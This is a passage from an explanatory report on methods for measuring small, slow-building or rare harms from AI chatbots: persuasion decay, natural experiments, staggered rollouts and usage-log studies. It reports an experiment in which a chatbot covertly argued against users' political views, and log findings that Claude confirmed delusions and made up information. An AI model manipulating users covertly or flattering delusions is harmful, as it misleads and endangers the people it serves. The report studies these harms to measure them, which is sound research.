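In the invented example, suppose the chatbot's extra risk builds up in this way before levelling off at 20,000 cases a year. If r is 0.9, the extra risk among new users would average only 36% of its final level over their first eight weeks, so researchers who ran an eight-week trial and scaled the result up to a year would estimate about 7,200 cases. If r is 0.5, they would estimate about 17,500. Even if the developer removed the harmful tendency overnight, about 3,500 more cases would follow with an r of 0.9, compared with about 400 with an r of 0.5.

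The model assumes that δ and r stay the same, but they might change for several reasons. One is habituation, where people respond less and less to a repeated influence. If r is 0.9 and each week adds 10% less than the week before, the total peaks at about 0.039 SD after nine or ten weeks and then falls back towards zero.

Trust could have the opposite effect. Someone who has found a chatbot reliable on recipes and spreadsheets may become more willing to believe it about taxes, which would raise δ. Heavier use would also raise δ, and people who keep using ChatGPT appear to send more messages over time, according to OpenAI's figures.

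Counter-arguments from friends, newspapers or rival campaigns could reduce both δ and r. In their review of research on political messages, Baum and colleagues cite a study in which a second like-minded editorial polarised readers further, but by less than the first. Other work they cite suggests that repetition may add nothing, and that hearing opposing arguments can undo the effect.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

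The most direct test so far of a chatbot's repeated influence on political views is a field experiment from November 2026. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

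| | Change in attitude | Change on a yes/no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 SD | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 percentage points |

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. A strength of the experiment is that the comparison group also had a chatbot, so the 0.034 SD measures what the hidden arguments added, not the effect of using a chatbot.

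If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, which implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.12 around the estimate of 0.034 SD. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions might narrow it to between −0.03 and 0.09. That is easily precise enough to show that hidden persuasion was much weaker than the open conversation, but the true effect could still be zero, or more than twice as large as the estimate.

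The result also reflects both how persuasive the hidden arguments were and how often they came up, which would differ between topics. Most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot often. If users raised a subject every day, such as their health or their marriage, a slanted chatbot would have many more opportunities to persuade them.

The eight-week figure also doesn't show how large the effect would later become, because that depends on r. If r were 0.5, the effect would already have levelled off at 0.034 SD. If r were 0.9, it would eventually reach about 0.06 SD, and if r were 0.98, it would reach about 0.15 SD after a year and continue to grow.

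### Is one percentage point small?

One percentage point is small compared with 21, but the hidden approach can reach far more people. If it moved one in 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users, that would be a million people. An open conversation that moved 21 in 100 would have to reach about 4.8 million users to move as many. Chen and colleagues got a response rate of about 0.9% from their Meta advertisements. If only that share of the chatbot's users took part, the open conversation would move about 186,000 people, less than a fifth as many as the hidden approach.

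Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Hidden persuasion largely avoids the problem of getting attention, but Kalla's result suggests that reaching people during an ordinary chat may achieve much less than holding their attention for a whole conversation about the subject.

A million is probably too high for a campaign that wanted to push everyone in the same direction. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed. If a developer did this to every user, supporters and opponents would move towards each other, and overall support might hardly change. A developer who wanted to increase support could convert only the people who didn't already support the policy. If those people made up half of the users, the gain would be about 500,000. The estimate of one percentage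 point is also imprecise. With groups of 1,050 and no adjustment for earlier answers, its 95% interval would be roughly −3 to +5 points.

### How much of an effect remains

Follow-up surveys provide evidence about r. In the three large British experiments from 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed some participants again one month after they talked with GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in opinion remained.

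Hackenburg and colleagues have now run a much longer follow-up to the comparison of AI with expert human persuaders. In September 2026, they asked participants to rate the same political issues again, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of roughly 4,050 people did so.

| Persuader | Immediate effect | Effect 5 to 10 months later (95% interval) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
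| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

The AI's lead over the humans had shrunk to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4), but its effect was still statistically significant and the humans' was not. The 14% is uncertain, since dividing the ends of the interval by the immediate effect gives a range of about 3% to 26%. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but people who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked to a human, and the AI's lead remained when the analysis accounted for dropout.

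The effect on charitable giving was less durable. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, participants received another £1 and could again give any part of it to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the professional canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI group gave 1.4 pence more than the canvassers' group, with an interval from 2.2 pence less to 5.0 pence more.

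### Fast decay at first, slow decay later

The one-month and ten-month results don't fit a constant r. If about 40% of an effect remains after a month, it shrinks by roughly 20% a week. At that rate, less than 0.1% would remain after ten months, but the ten-month result was 14%.

A mixture of fast and slow decay fits better. Suppose 60% of each week's effect halves every week, while the other 40% loses only 2.4% a week. About 39% would then remain after a month and 14% after ten months, which matches both studies. With a δ of 0.01 SD, the total would eventually reach about 0.18 SD, compared with 0.05 SD if the effect always decayed by 20% a week. Nearly all of the 0.18 SD comes from the part that fades slowly.

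This curve is only an illustration, because the two studies used different AI models and issues, and two points can't establish its shape. But it shows why a one-month follow-up may poorly predict the effect of years of use, and why the small effect that remains after ten months matters more than its size suggests. A study of newspaper opinion articles, cited by Baum and colleagues, gives some support for such a pattern. The articles' effects fell by about half over ten days and then stayed at that level for up to a month.

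This evidence does not prove that the effects of conversations add up, because both follow-ups mainly measured how much of the effect of earlier conversations remained, rather than whether a tenth conversation on the same subject still adds anything after nine others. Hackenburg and colleagues recommend that future work test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

### Studies that found no decay

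A few experiments have found no loss of effect over one or two weeks. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people, mostly young adults in Hong Kong, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

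Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately after the conversation. Two weeks later, among the 47 people who returned, it was 6.81. Ratings for the control acts fell by about the same amount over those two weeks, 0.17 points, so there is little sign that the chatbot's own effect grew, although Teng and colleagues describe it as having strengthened. With only 47 people, the study could also have missed a substantial weakening of the effect.

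The design is also weak because the chatbot argued for leniency if a person's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. People who give an unusually high or low answer tend to give a less extreme one next time, so some ratings would have moved in the chatbot's direction anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as an explanation. The control average alone can't rule it out, because high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up can offset each other.

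In experiments on partisan news, Baum and colleagues found effects that ranged from near-complete decay to apparent growth. A Fox News article opposing the legalisation of marijuana moved readers by 0.14 points on the researchers' attitude scale (95% interval 0.00 to 0.27). Two weeks later, the effect was 0.22 points (0.07 to 0.37). In a later experiment, an MSNBC video made viewers want to break up 0.49 more technology companies on average, and about half of that effect remained after a week. The effect of a Fox News article on the same subject had almost disappeared by then.

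Chance probably explains much of this variation, since most of the intervals were wide. Dropout could also explain some of it, since only 38% of participants returned for the second survey in one technology experiment and 54% in the other. In the marijuana experiment, people chose another article to read a week after the first, which may have reinforced or weakened the original effect. Psychologists once proposed a "sleeper effect", in which persuasion takes time to appear, but Baum and colleagues note that more recent research has found it only in limited circumstances.

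There may also be real differences between topics. People hear new arguments about taxes and immigration all the time, and these can push an opinion back to where it was. They are much less likely to hear about the particular manager in Teng's scenario. They may also remember the rating they gave two weeks earlier and repeat it to be consistent, which is harder to do after ten months.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI retained at least as large a share of its persuasive effect as the human persuaders did. One might have expected the AI's effect to fade especially fast, because long, rapid messages give people less chance to think of objections, and opinions that people form without much thought tend not to last.

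### Why few studies test accumulation directly

The obvious way to test for accumulation is to expose some people to an influence once and others twice, then compare them. Baum and colleagues tried this in their marijuana experiment. They randomly assigned 1,194 people to read a Fox News article, an MSNBC article or an unrelated article, then randomly assigned them again a week later. This produced nine combinations, each with at most 148 people.

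The results were too imprecise to be useful. The 95% interval for the effect of two Fox News articles ran from −4.62 to 5.92 times the effect of a single one, so two articles might have had almost six times the effect of one, or a strong effect in the opposite direction.

The researchers then calculated how many people a better experiment would need for 80% power. They assumed that the second Fox News article adds as much to the effect as the first, which they considered unlikely.

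| Design | People needed |
|---|---|
| All nine combinations | 33,083 |
| Five combinations, enough to test both news sources | 18,379 |
| Three combinations, enough to test Fox News only | 11,028 |

Even the simplest design needs more than twice as many people as the 4,926 who completed the second survey, because everyone in the comparison has already read at least one article and the experiment has to detect the extra effect of the second. If the second article added only half as much as the first, the same design would need about four times as many people, or 44,000.

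Chatbot studies may need fewer people than studies of short news articles, because a persuasive conversation can have a much larger effect. But the repeated influence that matters most for a population is probably the weak, unintended slant of an ordinary assistant. If one week of use adds 0.01 SD, testing whether the second week adds as much as the first would take about 157,000 people per group.

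Kalla's experiment avoids part of this difficulty by measuring the accumulated effect directly, as does any trial that compares months of use with no use or with a different version of the chatbot. But a single measurement at the end can't show whether the effect has levelled off or is still growing. Measuring the same people at several points, including some time after they stop using the chatbot, would help to separate δ from r.

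### Loneliness and dependence

In a longer trial of chatbots and wellbeing, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in different ways for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Some typed, some talked to a neutral voice and some talked to a more engaging one. Within each group, the researchers assigned people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked.

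Voice chatbots at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text chatbots did, but this advantage shrank among people who used them heavily. Compared with open-ended conversation, discussing personal topics slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Across all the groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialized less with other people.

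Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it couldn't show whether using a chatbot makes people lonelier than not using one. With about 327 people per type of interface, and no adjustment for earlier scores, the trial had 80% power only for differences between interfaces of about 0.22 SD or larger, so it could have missed smaller ones. If the effect on loneliness built up with a weekly retention of 0.9, it would have reached only about a third of its final size by the end of the fourth week.

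A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), did include a group without a chatbot. It assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. But with around 90 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or larger, so it could have missed an effect large enough for many participants to notice.

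### Why "heavier users fared worse" is not a dose-response finding

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, researchers randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and conversation. Participants decided how long to spend beyond a daily minimum, and lonely people may have had more reason to keep talking. The trial therefore does not establish that heavy chatbot use causes loneliness, although news reports about it could easily give that impression.

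Measuring loneliness at the start helps but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one participant in ten goes through a breakup during the month. Those people become 10 points lonelier on a 100-point scale and spend 20 minutes a day with the chatbot, while everyone else spends five. At the end, the heavy users are 10 points lonelier than the others, even if the chatbot had no effect on anybody. The first questionnaire can't correct for this because the breakups came later. If the chatbot made the heavy users two points less lonely, they would still be eight points lonelier than everyone else, and the comparison would make the chatbot look harmful.

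The same objection applies to the finding that the advantage of voice shrank with heavy use. The average difference between voice and text comes from random assignment, but splitting each group by how much people chose to use the chatbot reintroduces self-selection. The companion trial has a similar problem. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, but the researchers had not assigned anyone to see it that way.

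A real dose-response experiment would randomly assign how much each person uses a chatbot. Researchers could ask one group to use it for five minutes a day and another for 30, or limit some accounts' daily use. They would then compare people by assigned group, including those who ignored the instructions. This would work for moderate use, but researchers could hardly assign someone to spend five hours a day with a companion chatbot, so they will probably have to study the heaviest users without random assignment.

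## Natural experiments and staggered rollouts

When a government blocks a chatbot, or a company releases a feature in one country months before another, researchers can compare whole places with and without the system. Such an event is called a natural experiment if the reasons for its timing and location had nothing to do with the outcome.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose the invented chatbot launches in one region a year before it reaches a neighbouring one.

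| | Risk in the year before | Risk in the year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the chatbot | 2.05% | 2.12% | +0.07 points |
| Region without it | 1.90% | 1.95% | +0.05 points |

After the launch, the two regions differed by 0.17 points, but most of that gap existed before the chatbot arrived. The rate rose by 0.07 points in the region with the chatbot and by 0.05 points in the region without it. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first, which leaves an effect of 0.02 points.

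The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both rates would have risen by the same amount without the chatbot. If the first region's population was ageing faster and its rate would have risen by 0.07 points anyway, the true effect is zero. Researchers usually check whether the two rates moved together in earlier years. This check can't rule out a local flu outbreak in the launch year, and two fluctuating rates can look parallel while drifting apart by 0.02 points a year.

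Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this method to study AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Google released them to all American users in May 2024 but did not make them a default in the European Union until 2025. The study compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with the German versions of the same articles. Average monthly visits from search engines fell from 4,222 to 3,559 for the English articles (15.7%) and from 624 to 557 for the German ones (10.8%). English articles get far more traffic, so the study compared proportions instead of subtracting visits:

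0.843 / 0.892 = 0.945, a relative fall of about 5.5%

A comparison with French articles gave an estimate of 4.8%. A simple before-and-after comparison would have given an effect of AI Overviews about three times as large. The data cover only five months before the launch, all in winter and spring, so they can't show whether English and German traffic normally diverge in summer.

### When launch dates differ

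With many regions and several launch dates, researchers have traditionally used a regression that allows for permanent differences between regions and for changes that affect every region in the same year. It can mislead badly if the effect grows after launch. Suppose a chatbot causes one extra case per 10,000 people in a region's first year and three in its second, and nothing else changes:

| Extra cases per 10,000 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
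|---|---|---|---|
| Region A (launch in year 2) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Region B (launch in year 3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Between years 1 and 2, A's rate rises by one and B's stays the same, which correctly gives an effect of +1. Between years 2 and 3, the regression uses A as the comparison for B, because A had the chatbot in both years. A's rate rises by two and B's by only one, which gives an effect of −1, so the chatbot seems to prevent a case. The regression averages the two estimates and gives an effect of zero.

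The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that the standard regression is a weighted average of many such comparisons, including the misleading ones. Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published a method the same year that avoids the misleading comparisons. It estimates a separate effect for each launch group at each date, comparing the group only with regions that don't yet have the system, and then averages the results. In the example, it would give +1 for year 2 and no estimate for year 3, because every region has the chatbot by then. To see the effect grow to three, researchers would need a region where the chatbot launched later.

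### Effects that individual trials miss

A trial that randomly assigns individuals compares people with and without a system, so it misses anything that affects both groups equally. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan warn that losing visitors could weaken publishers' incentives to maintain their content. If Wikipedia's articles got worse as a result, both groups would read the same worse articles, including people who never saw an AI Overview, and a trial would not detect the decline.

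The effect can also depend on how a system changes a whole market. *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities* (Zhang, Zheng and Yan, 2026) studied a leading Chinese website where counsellors answer questions in a free public forum and sell private consultations. After the site added an AI agent to the forum, counsellors posted more, but each post earned less recognition. Counsellors who were inactive in the forum lost paid work. A trial that gave the agent to randomly chosen patients could easily have missed this, because the same counsellors would have been competing for patients in both groups.

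Spillover can also bias a comparison between places. Some of the forum's extra activity came from a nearby forum without the agent. If 100 posts move from one forum to the other, a difference-in-differences comparison of the two shows a gain of 200, although the total hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues instead compared the community with another platform and with its own activity in a different year. They measured participation, so the results don't show whether patients got better.

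Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, used contract review dates to study GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The 5,414 firms in their sample had regular contract reviews with GitHub, on schedules set before Copilot existed. A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than a firm still waiting for its review, and its monthly hiring of technical workers was 7.6% lower. Among firms that adopted Copilot because of the review, quarterly hiring fell by an estimated 29%. Reviews had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot's launch or on the hiring of accountants and similar staff afterwards, which makes the result more credible.

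Even this design misses effects elsewhere in the market. People these firms didn't hire may have found jobs elsewhere, or the firms may have taken business from competitors, which then hired fewer people too. A study can capture a spillover only if its units are large enough to contain it.

Some influences reach everybody at about the same time. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) examines whether ChatGPT has changed how people talk, a change that could reach people who have never used it. It compares words instead of places. The researchers matched each word that ChatGPT favours with a combination of other words whose use had followed a similar pattern before ChatGPT's release. They excluded close synonyms, since people might have replaced these with ChatGPT's word. But if ChatGPT affected the whole language, every comparison word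 would be affected to some degree.

### The Change.org writing tool

In 2023, the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Writers in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before writers in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) analysed 279,131 petitions from before the tool arrived and from those eleven weeks.

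| Outcome | Effect of access to the tool (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Median length, previously 110 words | +54 words (47 to 60) |
| Reading level, previously grade 8 | +1.5 school grades (1.1 to 1.8) |
| Share of petitions with a comment within 30 days | −2.5 percentage points (−6.4 to 1.3) |

Petitions also became more alike. Independent raters thought petitions by people with access to the tool were, on average, better written and more persuasive, yet they did no better with the public. This may be because petitions compete for readers, so improving all of them at once helps none of them. If so, a trial that gave the tool to randomly chosen writers might have found a benefit that would disappear once everyone had it.

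The data are consistent with a six-point fall in the share of petitions that attracted a comment, so they don't establish that outcomes stayed the same. If Change.org had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the writers of the 42,111 petitions from those eleven weeks, the margin of error would have been about 0.9 points instead of 3.9. Comparing countries is less precise because national events affect many petitions at once. Australia, for example, held a national referendum in October 2023. Another analysis that used New Zealand and India gave similar results.

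Australians could still use ChatGPT to write petitions, so the study measured the effect of a built-in tool, not of AI writing in general.

### Italy's ban and ChatGPT's outages

Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 and allowed it back on 28 April. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues consider the ban a good natural experiment because the authority acted on privacy grounds, not in response to economic conditions.

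Studies of how the ban affected programmers disagree. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used data on more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It found that Italians with a listed employer or other organisation became about half as likely to release software in the first two working days of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this analysis with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users over four working days. It found no systematic effect on experienced programmers' overall output, while less experienced ones were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users through the full four weeks and found that productivity fell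 by 6.4%.

The studies used different periods, countries and measures of output, which probably explains part of the disagreement. They also all depend on a single country losing ChatGPT. Tens of thousands of users make each country's average precise, but anything else that happened only in Italy would affect all the Italian users together. Italians could also get around the ban, and in their first analysis Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians used more tools to do so. GitHub Copilot remained available as well. The studies therefore measured the effect of partly losing one product for a short time.

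*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports productivity gains from AI of 20% to 60% in controlled trials, 15% to 30% in field experiments, and generally less in natural experiments. AI may help less in ordinary work than in a trial, but natural experiments may also include many people who never used it, which would lower the average gain.

Outages are much shorter than Italy's ban, but there are more of them to study. Singapore Management University describes research finding that stock trading fell by roughly 10% of average volume while ChatGPT was down. Xiaoxue He estimated in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* that trading by small investors fell by 5.6%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 10%.

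These studies show that people rely on ChatGPT, as long as heavy demand on busy trading days didn't cause the outages. They can't show how people would think or feel after a year without it. Trading is also unusually easy to study because exchanges record it minute by minute, whereas opinion surveys and health records would rarely show a change over a few hours.

### What 50 regions could detect

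Suppose the invented chatbot launches in 25 randomly selected regions, and another 25 wait a year. Each region has two million people, all of whom would use it. Even after researchers subtract the national trend, each region's rate moves a little from year to year because of local outbreaks or changes in how hospitals record cases. If these movements have a standard deviation of s, then:

standard error = s × √(1/25 + 1/25) = 0.28s

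smallest effect detectable with 80% power = 2.8 × 0.28s ≈ 0.79s

| Ordinary yearly movement (s) | Smallest detectable effect | Extra cases among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 points (1% of the rate) | 0.016 points | about 16,000 |
| 0.06 points (3%) | 0.048 points | about 48,000 |
| 0.10 points (5%) | 0.079 points | about 79,000 |

The rollout could reliably detect the true effect of 0.02 points only if the regions' rates were very stable, with s below about 0.025 points. If s were 0.06 points, detecting that effect would take about 280 regions. A trial that randomly assigned the same 100 million people individually could detect an effect as small as about 0.008 points.

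These figures are optimistic because they assume that everybody uses the chatbot. If only 30% of residents used it, and there were no spillover, an effect of 0.02 points on each user would change a region's rate by 0.006 points. Averaging several earlier years would give a better baseline, but it wouldn't remove the fluctuations in the launch year.

### When no change is visible

National figures are even worse at detecting small effects, because they provide only one unit. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, uses the US midterm results to argue that AI's persuasive power in experiments has not carried over to real campaigns. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. If the advertisements had worked, Tadepalli reasons, Republicans should have gained a late swing that the polls partly missed. But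 the polls had underestimated the Democrats.

How much this rules out depends on how wrong polls usually are. According to Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, Democrats beat their polls by an average of 3.5 points in 2026. The typical miss since 1998, in either direction, was 2.8 points. If such errors follow a normal distribution around zero, an average miss of 2.8 points implies a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so 95% of errors lie within about 6.9 points of zero. This gives a range for any late swing to the Republicans that the polls didn't capture:

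−3.5 ± 6.9 = −10.4 to +3.4 points

A late swing of five points to the Republicans is therefore hard to reconcile with the result, but a swing of half a point is entirely possible. Without that half point, Republicans would have fallen short of their polls by 4.0 points instead of 3.5, a difference too small to detect. Yet a half-point change in the margin between the parties means that 250,000 of every 100 million voters switched sides.

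Even the size of the polling error is uncertain by more than half a point. The day after the election, *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) put the error in the national House vote at roughly four points. Nine days later, with more votes counted, Morris put it at about five.

Morris blames most of the polling error on the models that predict who will vote. In his September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14, but his final published poll had a lead of 12. However, *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) notes that Democratic supporters were more likely to answer surveys, which on its own would have made the polls overstate their lead. With corrections of several points in either direction, there is little hope of isolating an effect of half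 a point.

Adding more elections would help only slowly. Detecting a half-point swing with 80% power would take about 380 elections with unrelated polling errors. Races held on the same day don't count separately, because their errors tend to go in the same direction. In 2026, for example, Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races.

The comparison with polls also misses any early influence. If chatbots had changed people's minds in the spring, the autumn polls would already have included the change. And since nobody assigned the advertising at random, Republicans might have done even worse without it.

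Tadepalli has better evidence for low exposure. In one campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of the targeted voters responded, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most 0.34% of the targeted voters. If one in five of these engaged voters changed their vote, fewer than one in 1,000 targeted voters would have switched. This estimate limits the campaign's effect far more tightly than the election result does, but it doesn't apply to the assistants people already use every day.

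### Planning a release as an experiment

Companies often release products in stages, as Facebook did when it opened to one American college after another. They usually choose the order for business reasons, so researchers must argue that early and late places would have followed parallel trends without the product. If a developer randomized the order, a region with a fast-ageing population would be as likely to get the product late as early.

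A developer with a new version of a chatbot could pair regions that had similar past rates of the outcomes being measured, then toss a coin to decide which region in each pair gets the new version. The other region would keep the old version for a fixed period. Before the first launch, the developer would publish the outcomes, the planned analysis and the smallest effect of interest. It would also calculate how small an effect the rollout could detect, so that nobody later mistook an imprecise result for evidence of safety.

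The delay would have to be long enough for effects to build up, and the developer would have to keep both versions unchanged until then. Corpus and colleagues had to exclude 26 weeks of Change.org data because the company was still testing the tool on an unknown share of users and experimenting with its instructions.

A more elaborate design could measure spillover separately. The developer would give the new version to a random 20% of users in some regions and 80% in others. Comparing users with and without the new version within a region would show its direct effect, and comparing people without it across regions would show whether other people's use of it affected them.

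The main ethical objection concerns consent, because users might be able to opt out but other residents could not opt out of spillover. A developer could reply that it was going to release the product in stages anyway, so drawing lots changes only which regions go first. That reply is weaker if the experiment lengthens the delay, since people in the delayed regions would miss out on any improvement, such as better medical answers. It fails if the developer already suspects serious harm, because the developer should then fix the product before releasing it to anyone. An independent committee could monitor the early results and end the comparison if they showed a clear benefit or harm.

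Companies also have commercial reasons to refuse. A delay costs revenue and may send customers to a rival, which would also make the comparison less clear. Bertomeu and colleagues think an experiment that withholds AI from randomly chosen firms is unlikely, because the firms could lose important benefits. Using existing contract dates, as in the Copilot study, would avoid some of these losses. But the product may change before the results arrive, and Raymond and Dillon acknowledge that any single study covers only one generation of it. A developer might also prefer not to produce evidence that its product is harmful.

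It is too late to test the first release of the largest chatbots, because few regions still have no users. Researchers could still use a planned rollout to test whether a new version is better or worse than the old one, but not to learn what would have happened if people had never had chatbots.

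## Usage logs and case reports: severe harm to a few behind a small average

Trials and rollouts estimate an average effect, but a chatbot's effects may differ from person to person. Suppose a chatbot raises the average score on a depression questionnaire by 0.01 SD. It may have raised everyone's score by 0.01 SD, or raised the scores of 1% of users by 1 SD and left the other 99% unchanged.

| Among 100 million users | Everyone shifts by 0.01 SD | One in 100 shifts by 1 SD |
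|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0.01 SD | 0.01 SD |
| Extra people more than 2 SD above the original mean | about 54,500 | about 136,000 |
| Extra people more than 3 SD above it | about 4,500 | about 21,400 |

The last column assumes that the affected people started with a typical mix of scores.

Researchers can't tell from a trial whose scores changed because of the chatbot, since they observe each person either with the chatbot or without it. If a user's score rises by 1 SD during the trial, the cause may be the chatbot or something else, such as losing her job.

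Researchers can still compare how widely scores vary in the two groups. If one person in 100 shifted by one SD, the chatbot group's scores would be about 0.5% more spread out. Detecting that difference would take about 320,000 people per group, roughly twice as many as detecting the average effect. Even then, the result would be ambiguous, because a chatbot that raised half of its users' scores by 0.11 SD and lowered the other half's by 0.09 SD would have the same average effect and almost exactly the same effect on the spread.

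Researchers can study a chatbot's effect on outcomes that come and go, such as mood, by having each person switch several times between using it and not using it. They can't do this for a first psychotic episode or a suicide.

### How many people could have been harmed

With a yes/no outcome, there is no separate spread to compare, because the risk in each group is all that a trial measures. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, worked out the narrowest possible limits on the share of people harmed. Here "harmed" means that a person has the bad outcome with the chatbot but would not have had it otherwise. In terms of the two risks, the limits are:

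smallest share harmed = risk with the chatbot − risk without it (or zero, if this is negative)

largest share harmed = risk with the chatbot, or 1 − risk without it, whichever is smaller

In the invented example, the risks are 2.02% and 2.00%, so the chatbot harms between 0.02% and 2.02% of its users. The two extremes look like this:

| What happens to users | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|
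| Bad outcome only with the chatbot (harmed) | 20,000 | 2,020,000 |
| Bad outcome only without it (protected) | 0 | 2,000,000 |
| Bad outcome either way | 2,000,000 | 0 |
| No bad outcome either way | 97,980,000 | 95,980,000 |

Both columns give 2,020,000 cases with the chatbot and 2,000,000 without it. A larger trial would not narrow the range, because it remains even when researchers know both risks exactly. The upper extreme is implausible for most illnesses, since it requires the chatbot to protect everyone who would otherwise have fallen ill. But researchers can't rule out that extreme, or anything in between, from the data alone.

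Knowing more about the users can narrow the range. Suppose the chatbot causes 50,000 extra cases among young users and prevents 30,000 among older ones. The net effect is still 20,000 extra cases, but researchers who analysed the age groups separately would know that the chatbot had harmed at least 50,000 people.

The upper limit is harder to reduce when the outcome is rare. Suppose medical records identify one million users who have a 90% risk of the outcome with or without the chatbot. The chatbot could have harmed at most 100,000 of them, because the rest would have had the outcome anyway. That would lower the overall limit from 2.02 million to 1.22 million. But identifying a group lowers the limit only if the group's risk is above about 50%, and few groups have such a high risk of a rare outcome.

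Kallus also considers the average effect on the worst-affected part of a population. For the worst-affected 1% of the invented chatbot's users, the average increase in risk could be anything from 2 to 100 percentage points.

### What Anthropic's logs show

Developers can also search their logs for conversations that seem to be going badly wrong. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues covered about a week in December 2025. A small AI model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on their potential for each kind of distortion. For distortion of the user's picture of reality, "severe" meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion or made up information.

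| Finding | Share of conversations (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (0.045% to 0.052%) |
| Signs that the user had taken an action that conflicted with their own values | 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%) |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. In the worst conversations, Claude agreed with users who believed they were under surveillance or divine. Some users later ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

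Most of the users who adopted distorted beliefs expressed no regret. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that relied on customer satisfaction to detect this kind of harm could therefore mistake harmful conversations for good ones.

Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, being off by one level can mean confusing "moderate" with "severe". Severe ratings are so rare that even a few errors matter. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076% rated severe.

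The figures for actual distortion are probably too low, since logs miss users who don't return. The researchers expect the rates to differ between chatbots. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or users' willingness to confide in a chatbot had changed.

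### What OpenAI's logs show

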